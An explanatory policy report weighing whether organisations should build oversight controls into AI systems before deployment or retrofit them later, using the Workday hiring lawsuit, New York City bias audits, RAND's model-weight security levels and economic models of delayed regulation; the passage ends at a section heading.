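# The cost of retrofitting controls onto AI systems already in deployment

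## What it means to add a control to an AI system already in use

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people, such as when ranking job applicants, assessing patients or looking for fraud. A control is a measure that limits or records what such a system does, or lets someone check, correct or stop it. It can be software, such as a log of every decision, or a procedure carried out by people, such as having a clerk read each rejection before it goes out. Adding a control to a system already in use is called a retrofit.

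Many people expect retrofits to be expensive and to remain incomplete. If they are right, governments and companies have a reason to pay for AI oversight now, before they know exactly which harms they are guarding against. Others would wait until a harm appears, and a third group would pay for a few cheap preparations and decide on the rest later. Much of this disagreement depends on how much retrofits actually cost and how complete they are.

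Suppose an employer has used a hiring-screening system for two years. The system scores each application against the job posting, and recruiters mostly read those with high scores. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It bought the system from a provider, the organisation that supplies it. A new rule requires the employer to add a log of each decision, a test for bias between groups of applicants, a human reviewer who can overrule the score, and a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

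Some rules already require controls on AI systems in use. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, US budget director Russell Vought (2025) ordered federal agencies to test and monitor their high-impact AI, train its operators, maintain human oversight and offer appeals where appropriate. The order covers both existing and new AI, and it presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact.

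### The steps of a retrofit

An organisation adding a control to an AI system already in use has to start by finding every copy and use of the system. Departments switch on features by themselves, and products bought for other purposes can include AI. Barbara Sondag, a privacy lawyer at the software company Intuit who favours building controls in early, suggests in *Governance isn't the brake, it's the engine* asking whether an organisation can list every AI system it runs, including third-party tools. She thinks many would have to "go ask around".

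Providers also have trouble knowing where their AI is in use. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Job applicants are suing it in California over AI features that they say discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Each customer decides whether to turn those features on, so a list of customers does not show which ones use them. The set of features has also grown. HR Dive reported that a judge ordered Workday to name the customers that had enabled HiredScore, an AI product that Workday acquired after the suit began.

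Adding a control can also mean reconstructing missing records. The Workday case, though a lawsuit rather than a retrofit, gives an idea of what that takes. The court needed to know which applicants the AI features had failed to recommend, and Workday's customers held that information. The *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) set out three stages. First, applicants fill in a form naming each employer they have applied to through Workday since September 2020. An outside administrator then checks the names against Workday's list of employers that used the features, using a second list of common misspellings and abbreviations. Finally, the lawyers seek each person's recommendation status from the employers.

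More than 15,000 people joined the case against Workday. In November 2026 Workday argued that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them, and that the data the two sides had exchanged contained no ages. The court will hear the argument in March 2027. With a log of the feature in use, the score and the outcome for each application, the court could answer most of the question.

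The bias test depends on old records as well. Under New York's rules the auditor works out a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and generally treat a lower figure as evidence of adverse impact. But the example also includes 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of 116 audits under the New York law, show how much such a gap can matter. If *x* applicants of unknown background might all belong to one group, that group's selection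 rate lies somewhere between these limits:

selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

Using the city's numbers, the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. This is the extreme case, since Gerchick and colleagues concede that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. Still, 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. The rules let an employer with too little real data use test data instead. In some audits, the test data included scores from a random-number function, which don't measure how the tool treats anyone.

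At this point the employer starts changing the system itself. Engineers add the log, a screen where a reviewer can overrule a score, and a way to reopen a closed application. They have to test the changed system and everything that depends on it, which may include an interview-booking program that reads the score directly. Gerchick and colleagues note that hiring often runs through several connected tools and that employers set different cut-off scores, so testing one tool alone can miss what happens to applicants. Recruiters who have relied on the score for two years then need training in when to overrule it.

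The last step is correcting past decisions, and part of that is impossible. The employer can rescore two years of applications and write to the people it wrongly turned away, but other people now have those jobs. The number of people to notify can also be very large. Workday speculated that "hundreds of millions" of people might be entitled to notice of the age claim. In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to leave people uninformed.

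If the employer had built the four controls at the start, it would still have paid for engineering, testing and training, but it would have trained recruiters once instead of twice. It would not have had to reconstruct records, and it would have avoided nearly all of the search. It would also have had fewer past decisions to correct, because a bias test in the first months would have caught a skewed score early. The test might have missed some skews, since a new tool has made few real decisions to test.

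### Where a control can sit

How hard an AI system is to change depends on which part has to change. Vought defines an AI model as the component that produces outputs from inputs, and an AI system as the wider tool or software that uses AI. A control can be added to the trained model, to the software around it, or to the staff and procedures of the organisation that uses it.

In the hiring example, the log, the cut-off score and any off switch belong in the software. The reviewer and the appeal route belong mostly to the organisation. Bias is harder to place. If it comes from the provider's training examples, it is in the model itself, and Sondag calls data decisions made at that stage "extraordinarily difficult to undo". The provider can train a new model or try machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular training data.

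The employer can do neither, because it does not own the model. Ownership can be divided further. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue in its case and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. Testing from outside, for example by sending queries to the service and studying the answers, can find a bias but not remove it. Vought requires this kind of testing when an agency cannot access the code, model or data.

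An employer that has deployed the model can work around it by lowering the cut-off or having a person read the applications that scored badly. Either is likely to be cheaper than a new model and may be good enough. But the scores remain skewed, and the reviewer sees them. If the employer asks reviewers to read only applications that passed the cut-off, the review won't help people whom the model wrongly scored below it.

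### Four kinds of cost

The one-off cost covers the search, the reconstruction, the engineering, the first audit and the first round of training. The running cost covers reviewers' wages, log storage and a new audit every year. An employer that had built the controls in from the start would also have most of these running costs, so they come more from having controls than from adding them late. Employers can also easily stop paying them. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or posted the new report where the researchers couldn't find it.

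Lost performance is what the organisation gives up because of the control. For example, hiring slows when a person has to read applications that the software used to sort, and a strong candidate may take another job in the meantime. Sometimes the organisation has to switch the system off. Vought told agencies to stop any high-impact use that lacks the required controls, but let them waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

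Interim harm is the damage done between deployment and when the control starts working. For the employer's applicants, that means every unfair rejection in the two years before the retrofit and during it.

A budget figure usually covers only the one-off and running costs, because those produce invoices and salaries. Lost performance, such as a vacancy that stays open for an extra fortnight, appears in another department's figures if it is recorded at all. Interim harm falls on people outside the organisation, many of whom never learn that software scored them. Official practice follows the same division. The cost analysis that Vought requires for each high-impact use summarises direct costs and expected savings, while agencies describe effects on people's rights separately and don't have to estimate them in money.

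Fines and lawsuits can, in principle, make companies pay for harm done before a control is added. New York City's AI hiring law sets penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of daily use could cost an employer about $546,000. In practice the risk has been small. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". Even under stricter enforcement, it would be hard to establish how long the harm had lasted, because in 86% of the audits they studied, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool.

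### The Collingridge dilemma

Two years earlier, the employer may not have known what to build. David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A better-known version begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Edge, *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

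New York's law shows the first half of the dilemma, that a control built early may not meet the final rules. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city published draft rules in September 2022. A second draft in December changed the calculation for tools that give scores. The final rules changed the definition of the technology again and added a count of applicants of unknown race or sex. An employer that had built its bias test in 2021 would probably have had to rebuild it.

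*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the loss of control over a technology to the groups that come to depend on it and have an interest in its continued use. For a hiring tool, these groups might include a recruitment team that has shrunk because the software sorts applications, and a provider with a contract to protect.

The dilemma also assumes that use will reveal the harm, which is not true of some AI systems. The Workday plaintiffs want to represent people who applied for jobs over a six-year period, and the two sides still dispute whether the AI scored most of those who have joined the age claim. An organisation that keeps no records can reach the stage where changes are expensive without having learned much. Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping options open and making technology easier to control. Genus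 and Stirling say later writers on responsible innovation have neglected these remedies.

### The retrofit multiple and completeness

Collingridge held that late control is costly, but his dilemma does not quantify the cost. The retrofit multiple, *k*, is the cost of adding a control later divided by the cost of including it at design. If the decision log would have cost the employer $50,000 at the start and costs $150,000 now (both invented figures), *k* is 3. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same kinds of cost, and a multiple calculated from budgets will normally leave out lost performance and interim harm.

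The cost ratio also needs to be read alongside completeness, the share of the systems, data or functions needing a control that it actually covers, because a retrofit can be cheap if it leaves most of the work undone. Suppose the employer fits its log to only 60% of the places where it uses the screening system. If a log built at the start would have covered them all, the employer has paid three times as much for 60% of the coverage, or five times as much for each place covered. The break-even formula for deciding whether to build early uses the cost ratio, completeness and the chance that anyone will need the control at all.

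Completeness can be the harder of the two to measure, because it requires knowing how many systems need the control. Gerchick and colleagues found New York bias audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although by one industry count more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes AI. The true completeness of the audits could be well above 2%, but no one can say how far above, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their own tools fall under the law and no public register lists the tools that do.

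## The case for building oversight before deployment

Engineers have long argued that fixing a design is cheaper than fixing a product that customers already use. Privacy by design, which Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s as a privacy regulator in Ontario, means protecting personal data from the first plans onward instead of reacting to breaches. Secure by design means that software makers build in protection against hackers, so customers don't have to add it themselves.

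*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, applies similar reasoning to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It argues that early choices about technology and rules can create "enduring path dependencies" that later choices have to fit around. Its case studies come from the founding of the internet. Email is a familiar example. The original standard did not check who had sent a message, and once mail servers everywhere relied on it, engineers could only add checks that older servers could ignore. The experts want policymakers to assess risks in advance, and to accept modelling, simulations and history as evidence alongside harms that have already happened.

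The case for early oversight rests on four claims about delay. Organisations come to depend on the system. No one can later recreate records that weren't kept. Users and suppliers gain a reason to resist change. And some kinds of oversight take years to build, so no one can set them up in an emergency.

### Dependence on the system

An employer can switch off new hiring software for a week in its first month with little disruption, because recruiters can still sort applications by hand. Two years later, the recruitment team is smaller and managers expect a shortlist within days, so switching the software off for a week stops hiring altogether. Engineers also have more connected programs to test each time they change the software.

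An organization can come to depend on AI systems without anyone deciding that it should. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick, pack and check them. Employment figures don't reflect the change because every job still exists, but the warehouse can no longer run without the robots' software. Liu expects such changes to spread quickly once many kinds of robot share the same general AI model, because one software update could improve all of them. Most of these general-purpose robots are still in research, pilots or early commercial use.

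Shared software could make retrofits cheaper, because the same kind of update that gives a thousand robots a new skill can give them a speed limit or a log. The warehouses using the robots would still have to retrain staff and adjust their work, so the saving is mostly in engineering.

### Records that nobody kept

A log added after deployment doesn't include the decisions the system made before then. A search like the one in the Workday case can recover part of that record, at some expense, but only where someone kept the data for another reason.

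Governments face the same problem when they want to know how AI has changed work. Liu notes that official statistics count industrial robots (177 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2024) but not the tasks that moved from people to machines. Without a description of the work before the robots arrived, researchers have nothing to compare the present with. Liu wants governments to require standard reports on where organisations deploy such systems and which tasks they replace.

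In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined public accounts of AI failures for signs that organisations were monitoring their AI systems. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and narrowed them to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They excluded scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, so that the remaining cases were mostly failures of deployed systems.

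A program then searched the reports for keywords linked to nine provisions in the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST. It treated words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" as signs that an organisation had withdrawn its system. For each provision that applied, it marked the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

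The program found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the 480 incidents, but continuous monitoring in only 9.4%. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators brought 95% of the incidents to light, while the organisations' own monitoring caught only 24 (5%). Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that organisations mostly act after the harm and under outside pressure, and they recommend setting up monitoring before anything goes wrong.

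The 57.5% figure also gives some support to waiting, because it suggests that organisations can often withdraw a system late. But they withdrew these systems after the harm, and the study did not measure what withdrawal cost them or whether the systems later came back.

The 9.4% is harder to interpret, because public incident records can miss controls that existed. A company that monitors its system well may fix a fault before any outsider notices, so the fault never reaches the database. If the fault does become public, journalists have more reason to report that the company withdrew the product than to describe its internal monitoring. The true share of organisations with monitoring is therefore probably higher. Keyword searches can also overcount controls, since a report that campaigners demanded a suspension may contain the same words as a report that a company carried one out. Mumtaz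 and colleagues leave it to future research to check the program's coding against expert judgement.

Mumtaz and colleagues found that 87.5% of incidents caught by internal monitoring fully or partly met the AI Act's monitoring provision, against 5.3% of other incidents. They warn that 24 incidents is a small sample and that organisations with monitoring may be better run in general. Much of the gap may also come from the method. The program they used to assess incidents counted how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so those caught by internal monitoring were already likely to pass.

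### Users and suppliers with something to lose

The article in the UCLA Law Review argued that once a technology is in use, the people who rely on it or sell it have a reason to defend it. Before release, recruiters and providers have little to protect, but afterward a control that slows hiring could make recruiters miss their targets, and one that exposes bias could lose the provider its next contract.

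Competition among the companies building frontier models adds to this resistance. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of these companies describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. A company that adopts a costly control alone may lose ground to its rivals, even if all of them would accept it together.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, therefore wants the law to bind every company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for US legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

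- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test these models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
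- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has started with its own 14-day wait. Amodei also doesn't think lawsuits alone would make companies careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and wants both regulation and liability.

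Other supporters of early action think this is too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

Suppliers can also benefit from rules. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. Investors don't always punish restraint, either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and a 14-day wait costs far less than a pause would.

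### Oversight that takes years to build

If, for example, a control takes three years to build but people need it in two, they will spend at least a year without it. Extra money may shorten the work, but it cannot always buy specialised hardware, experienced staff or trust between governments at short notice.

Protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is a good example of a control that should be in place before deployment. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot retrofit controls onto that copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words.

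RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and set out five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. The lower levels consist largely of good ordinary practice, such as using multifactor authentication and keeping weights on a few monitored servers. At level 4, developers have to move critical protections from software into hardware, which may mean changing how they set up data centres. Level 5 adds a completely isolated network for storing the weights and eight independent layers of security, and it needs some equipment that nobody had yet developed.

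In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and said that some work "may require years to implement". It generally advised finishing one level before investing in the next. But a developer that must move up several levels within a few years should identify the slow measures and start them alongside the basic ones.

The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought that level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If either group is right, starting early on level 5 has little benefit.

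Developers were still behind when the security researcher Lisa Thiergart said in a later talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, that "we are not on track to have the optionality to deploy SL5". In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is enough time to improve procedures and software, but probably not to build a new kind of data centre.

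Agreements between rivals can take even longer to put in place than hardware. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, collects some of the signatories' reasons, including those of three OpenAI employees. Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks that having no plan for one "would be negligent". Jason Wolfe wants countries to be able to verify that others are keeping to an agreement. Geoff Penington points out that companies coordinating a slowdown could run into antitrust law.

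Political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

Building controls early does not guarantee that they will work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants much stronger action than the letter requests, doubts that security measures and oversight would help once AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the letter but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

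### Which controls the arguments cover

The four arguments apply to different controls to very different degrees:

| Control | Does dependence make it costlier to add? | Does it need old records? | Will users or suppliers resist it? | Does it take years to build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | A little | Only to cover past decisions | Sometimes | No |
| Bias test | A little | Often | Often | Rarely |
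| Human review of rejections | Yes | No | Often | No |
| Off switch | Yes | No | Often | No |
| Strongest protection of model weights | Yes | No | Often | Yes |
| Tools for slowing frontier AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Dependence on the system is the only factor that raises the cost of retrofitting every control, because wider use means more places to install the control and more connected software to test. The effect is small for a log that copies the system's outputs and large for an off switch, because people have to manage without the system whenever it is off. Resistance is also common, but it depends on how much the control burdens the people who would have to accept it. Recruiters, for example, may welcome a log that helps them explain their decisions. Lawmakers can also reduce resistance by announcing a requirement early, even if companies build the control later.

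Lost records matter mainly for controls that review past decisions, such as a bias test on past applicants or an appeal against an old rejection. A spending limit works without past records. Long lead times matter for controls that need new hardware, scarce specialists or agreement between rivals, but an employer can have a clerk reading rejections within weeks.

The arguments from lost records and long build times are narrower than those from dependence and resistance, but stronger where they apply. Dependence and resistance mostly raise the cost of adding a control after deployment relative to building it beforehand, so an organisation that is willing to pay can often still add it. If the records are gone, paying more may not help, and the retrofit stays incomplete. If the control takes years to build, harm continues until it is ready.

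Builders have to know enough to build something useful, so even a long lead time does not justify starting as early as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would therefore now be well spent.

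## The case for waiting until the need is clear

Amodei thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have taught researchers little, so he accepts that a control can come too early. Other people think most controls proposed today are also too early. They would let organisations deploy AI systems, see what goes wrong, and add controls where they prove necessary. Each retrofit might be expensive, but organisations would need fewer of them.

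Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute think tank in Washington, calls this approach permissionless innovation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a Mercatus Center book, he argues that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He writes that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their invention is harmless.

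### Harms that may never arrive

An organisation that builds controls against ten possible harms, only two of which occur, has paid for eight controls it didn't need. The decision log costs $50,000 at the start or $150,000 later. If there is a one-in-five chance that anyone will ever need it, the expected cost of waiting is $30,000. Waiting can therefore save money even when retrofits cost three times as much, though the $30,000 leaves out any harm to applicants before the log works.

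David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks people exaggerate the danger from AI. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

It is hard to check how many feared harms were false alarms, because when a harm doesn't happen, the record doesn't show whether a control prevented it. Some harms also can't be undone. According to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer supports precautions if regulators can show that a technology could have "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences".

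Few AI systems would meet all three conditions. A very dangerous model that could be stolen might, but a hiring system that unfairly rejects applicants would not, even though those applicants can't get the jobs back. The Collingridge dilemma also applies, since regulators would have to prove their case before the harm happened.

Officials sometimes decide that the need is clear before much harm has occurred. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner in May 2026 describes how some Trump officials came to favour regulating AI "like an FDA drug" after new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, proved able to find and exploit software flaws quickly. These officials acted on evidence of what the models could do, and getting that evidence required testing.

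### Rules that aim at the wrong features

Early rules can miss their target, as New York City's repeated changes to its bias test suggest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo finds larger examples in the EU's AI Act, criticising it for "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems".

One example is the Act's test for general-purpose models that could pose risks across society, which presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Raposo thinks only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses that line. Training computation is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

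Raposo's other example is the technical standards that providers of high-risk systems can follow to show they comply. The European standards bodies are still writing them, and the same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education. As a result, "a standard workable for one is close to meaningless for another".

Safety research can go out of date too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when AI developers should pause to do it. In the model, the fraction of safety knowledge that remains useful after AI capability rises by an amount Δ*F* is:

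fraction retained = e^(−*d*Δ*F*)

Here *d* measures how quickly the knowledge loses its value. If half the value remains after one unit of progress, only an eighth remains after three. More capable AI models may also make the research more productive, which is another reason to do it later. But waiting leaves people exposed to the earlier hazards, and the model includes the harm from that exposure. If knowledge keeps its full value and research doesn't become more productive, pausing to learn first is best.

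The same reasoning suggests treating controls differently according to how quickly they become outdated. A threshold based on training computation may need revising within a few years, while a log of what a system decided about each person remains useful whichever model made the decision.

### Fixed costs and large firms

Many compliance costs are much the same for companies of any size. Suppose legal advice, documentation and an audit cost $200,000 a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up earning $1 million, but 0.002% for a company earning $10 billion. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) quotes Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about government and technology, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Critics have long complained that the GDPR weighs more heavily on small companies.

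Sacks makes this argument against Amodei's November 2026 plan, which he calls "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him describing the plan's requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks the requirements would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses now use.

Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which few companies train. The objection is therefore strongest if the law also covers customised versions of those models, or if lawmakers later extend it to smaller ones. Exempting small models also has risks. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about them too, especially those that people can download and change until few safeguards remain.

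*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that the government should regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This addresses Sacks's concern about regulatory capture better than a delay would, because capture depends on who writes the rules. The largest companies may have even more influence by the time lawmakers return to the subject.

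The evidence that regulation holds back innovation is also weaker than critics of regulation often suggest. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, describe the findings on EU technology rules as mixed. They see more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. Confusing early rules create that uncertainty, but so does an open-ended wait, because a start-up that expects some rule in three years can't plan for it without knowing what it will require.

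### The cost of delay

If a developer delays a useful system to build controls first, the people it would have helped go without that help in the meantime. Shortcuts can be worth taking because they bring benefits sooner. For example, programmers who stored years as two digits saved memory for decades before anyone had to repair the code.

According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, self-driving cars cut the risk of accidents, deaths and injuries by 91%. If that is even roughly right, slowing their spread would mean more deaths. The article also describes an American entrepreneur whose software fits lessons to what each child doesn't yet know. He planned to stay out of Europe because he thought the AI Act would soon make such a product illegal. The Act puts conditions on high-risk systems rather than banning them, but European pupils will still go without the product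 if the company stays away.

Self-driving cars are an awkward example for permissionless innovation because they spread under early controls. California requires companies to get a permit before they test driverless cars on public roads, and to report collisions. The reports help outsiders check how safe the cars are.

Delay also matters more for some controls than for others. A developer can add a log while finishing the rest of the product, but a requirement to wait for an approved auditor could hold up the launch for months.

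### What protects people in the meantime

People who favour waiting generally rely on liability, existing law and voluntary practice. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. Sacks does not object to companies slowing down on their own, but opposes a new approval process and any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

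Thierer points to state laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security. Massachusetts's attorney general has said these laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Thierer wants Congress to stop states from requiring AI audits and impact assessments, but to leave them free to act against harmful uses after they occur. Thierer would have NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee frontier models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the rest of Thierer's approach as industry self-regulation supported by "soft law", meaning guidance that companies follow voluntarily.

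Lawsuits need evidence, as the long effort to reconstruct records in the Workday case shows. Audits can supply some of it, so a ban on mandatory audits would weaken the discrimination laws that Thierer relies on. The EU will extend strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026 by treating it as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the new rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination alone, so they would not help a rejected job applicant.

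Liability can discourage innovation too. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting in medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. If AI developers reacted the same way, relying on lawsuits would not avoid the harm from delay.

On 29 September 2026, the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House to "self-police". VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that there had been no new laws and "no real enforcement" since Amodei's first call for oversight that month.

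### Waiting to learn and merely postponing

Waiting is most useful if someone gathers evidence in the meantime. A government or company is only postponing the decision unless it has a plan for which harms to look for, who will measure them, and what result would lead it to add a control.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a mathematical model to show when deploying first is the better way to learn. Society can adopt an AI system for two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period but has a probability *μ* of causing damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. In this model full adoption always reveals the damage if it exists, so society can withdraw the system before the second period. If *δ* is the weight given to the future, the expected value of full adoption is:

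*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the chance of damage is 40%, and both periods count equally. Society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. It then expects to gain 0.6 in the second, because it continues only if the system is harmless. Deploying first is therefore worth 0.4 overall, despite the expected loss in the first period.

If society cannot withdraw the system, it expects to lose 0.2 in each of the two periods, so full adoption is worth −0.4. A retrofit falls between this case and withdrawal at no cost. If stopping the damage costs *c*, society has a 40% chance of having to pay it, so deploying first is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 1, the benefit from one period of use.

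The advantage of waiting also depends on noticing the damage. If society has only a 50% chance of detecting it, there is a 20% chance that society keeps using a harmful system, and the expected gain of 0.4 falls to zero. Organisations' own monitoring revealed few of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, so deployers may learn little unless they set up monitoring beforehand.

Testing before release can sometimes provide the same evidence. Gans notes that regulators already screen drugs and medical treatments this way, and in such cases there is no need to hurry deployment to learn about harms. Laboratory tests are less informative when people change their behaviour in response to a system, as students may do with generative AI. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments that can reveal harms while the damage can still be limited.

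*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) reaches a similar compromise. In its model, a company and its regulator learn about a technology both as its use grows and as time passes, since some side effects appear slowly. Scaling up is irreversible, but waiting delays the benefits. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up by each date and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The paper proves that this policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows.

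An employer could apply the idea by trying hiring software in one department and extending it only after a bias test. A regulator would need a way to measure use, and the legal power to enforce the cap, before the technology spread.

Raposo's criticism of the EU shows how waiting can become postponement. Raposo wants lawmakers to redesign the AI Act, and warns that "buying time is not free" when they delay its high-risk rules without fixing them. A provider that lacks a finished standard today may still lack one at the new deadline. The EU can learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision, but lawmakers also gave countries an extra year, until August 2027, to open one. Raposo doubts that sandboxes will attract many companies, because participants remain liable for any harm and get little in return beyond guidance.

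In the United States, Thierer has argued for a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* describes a 2025 proposal to stop states and cities from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI for ten years. The proposal failed, partly because lawmakers did not want to undercut what states were already doing about privacy and AI voice cloning, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The moratorium would probably have cut off a source of evidence by stopping New York City from enforcing its hiring law, which produced the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied.

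## Preparing early and deciding later, with a break-even calculation

A third group would pay now for preparatory measures, which are cheap early features that make a fuller control easier to add later. They would leave the expensive controls until evidence shows they are needed. The employer with the hiring software might log every score, list each place where recruiters use the system, and make sure the office can manage without it for a week. The employer might also announce in advance that, for example, if the impact ratio for any group falls below 0.8, a person will read every rejection until the provider has fixed the model.

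### If-then commitments

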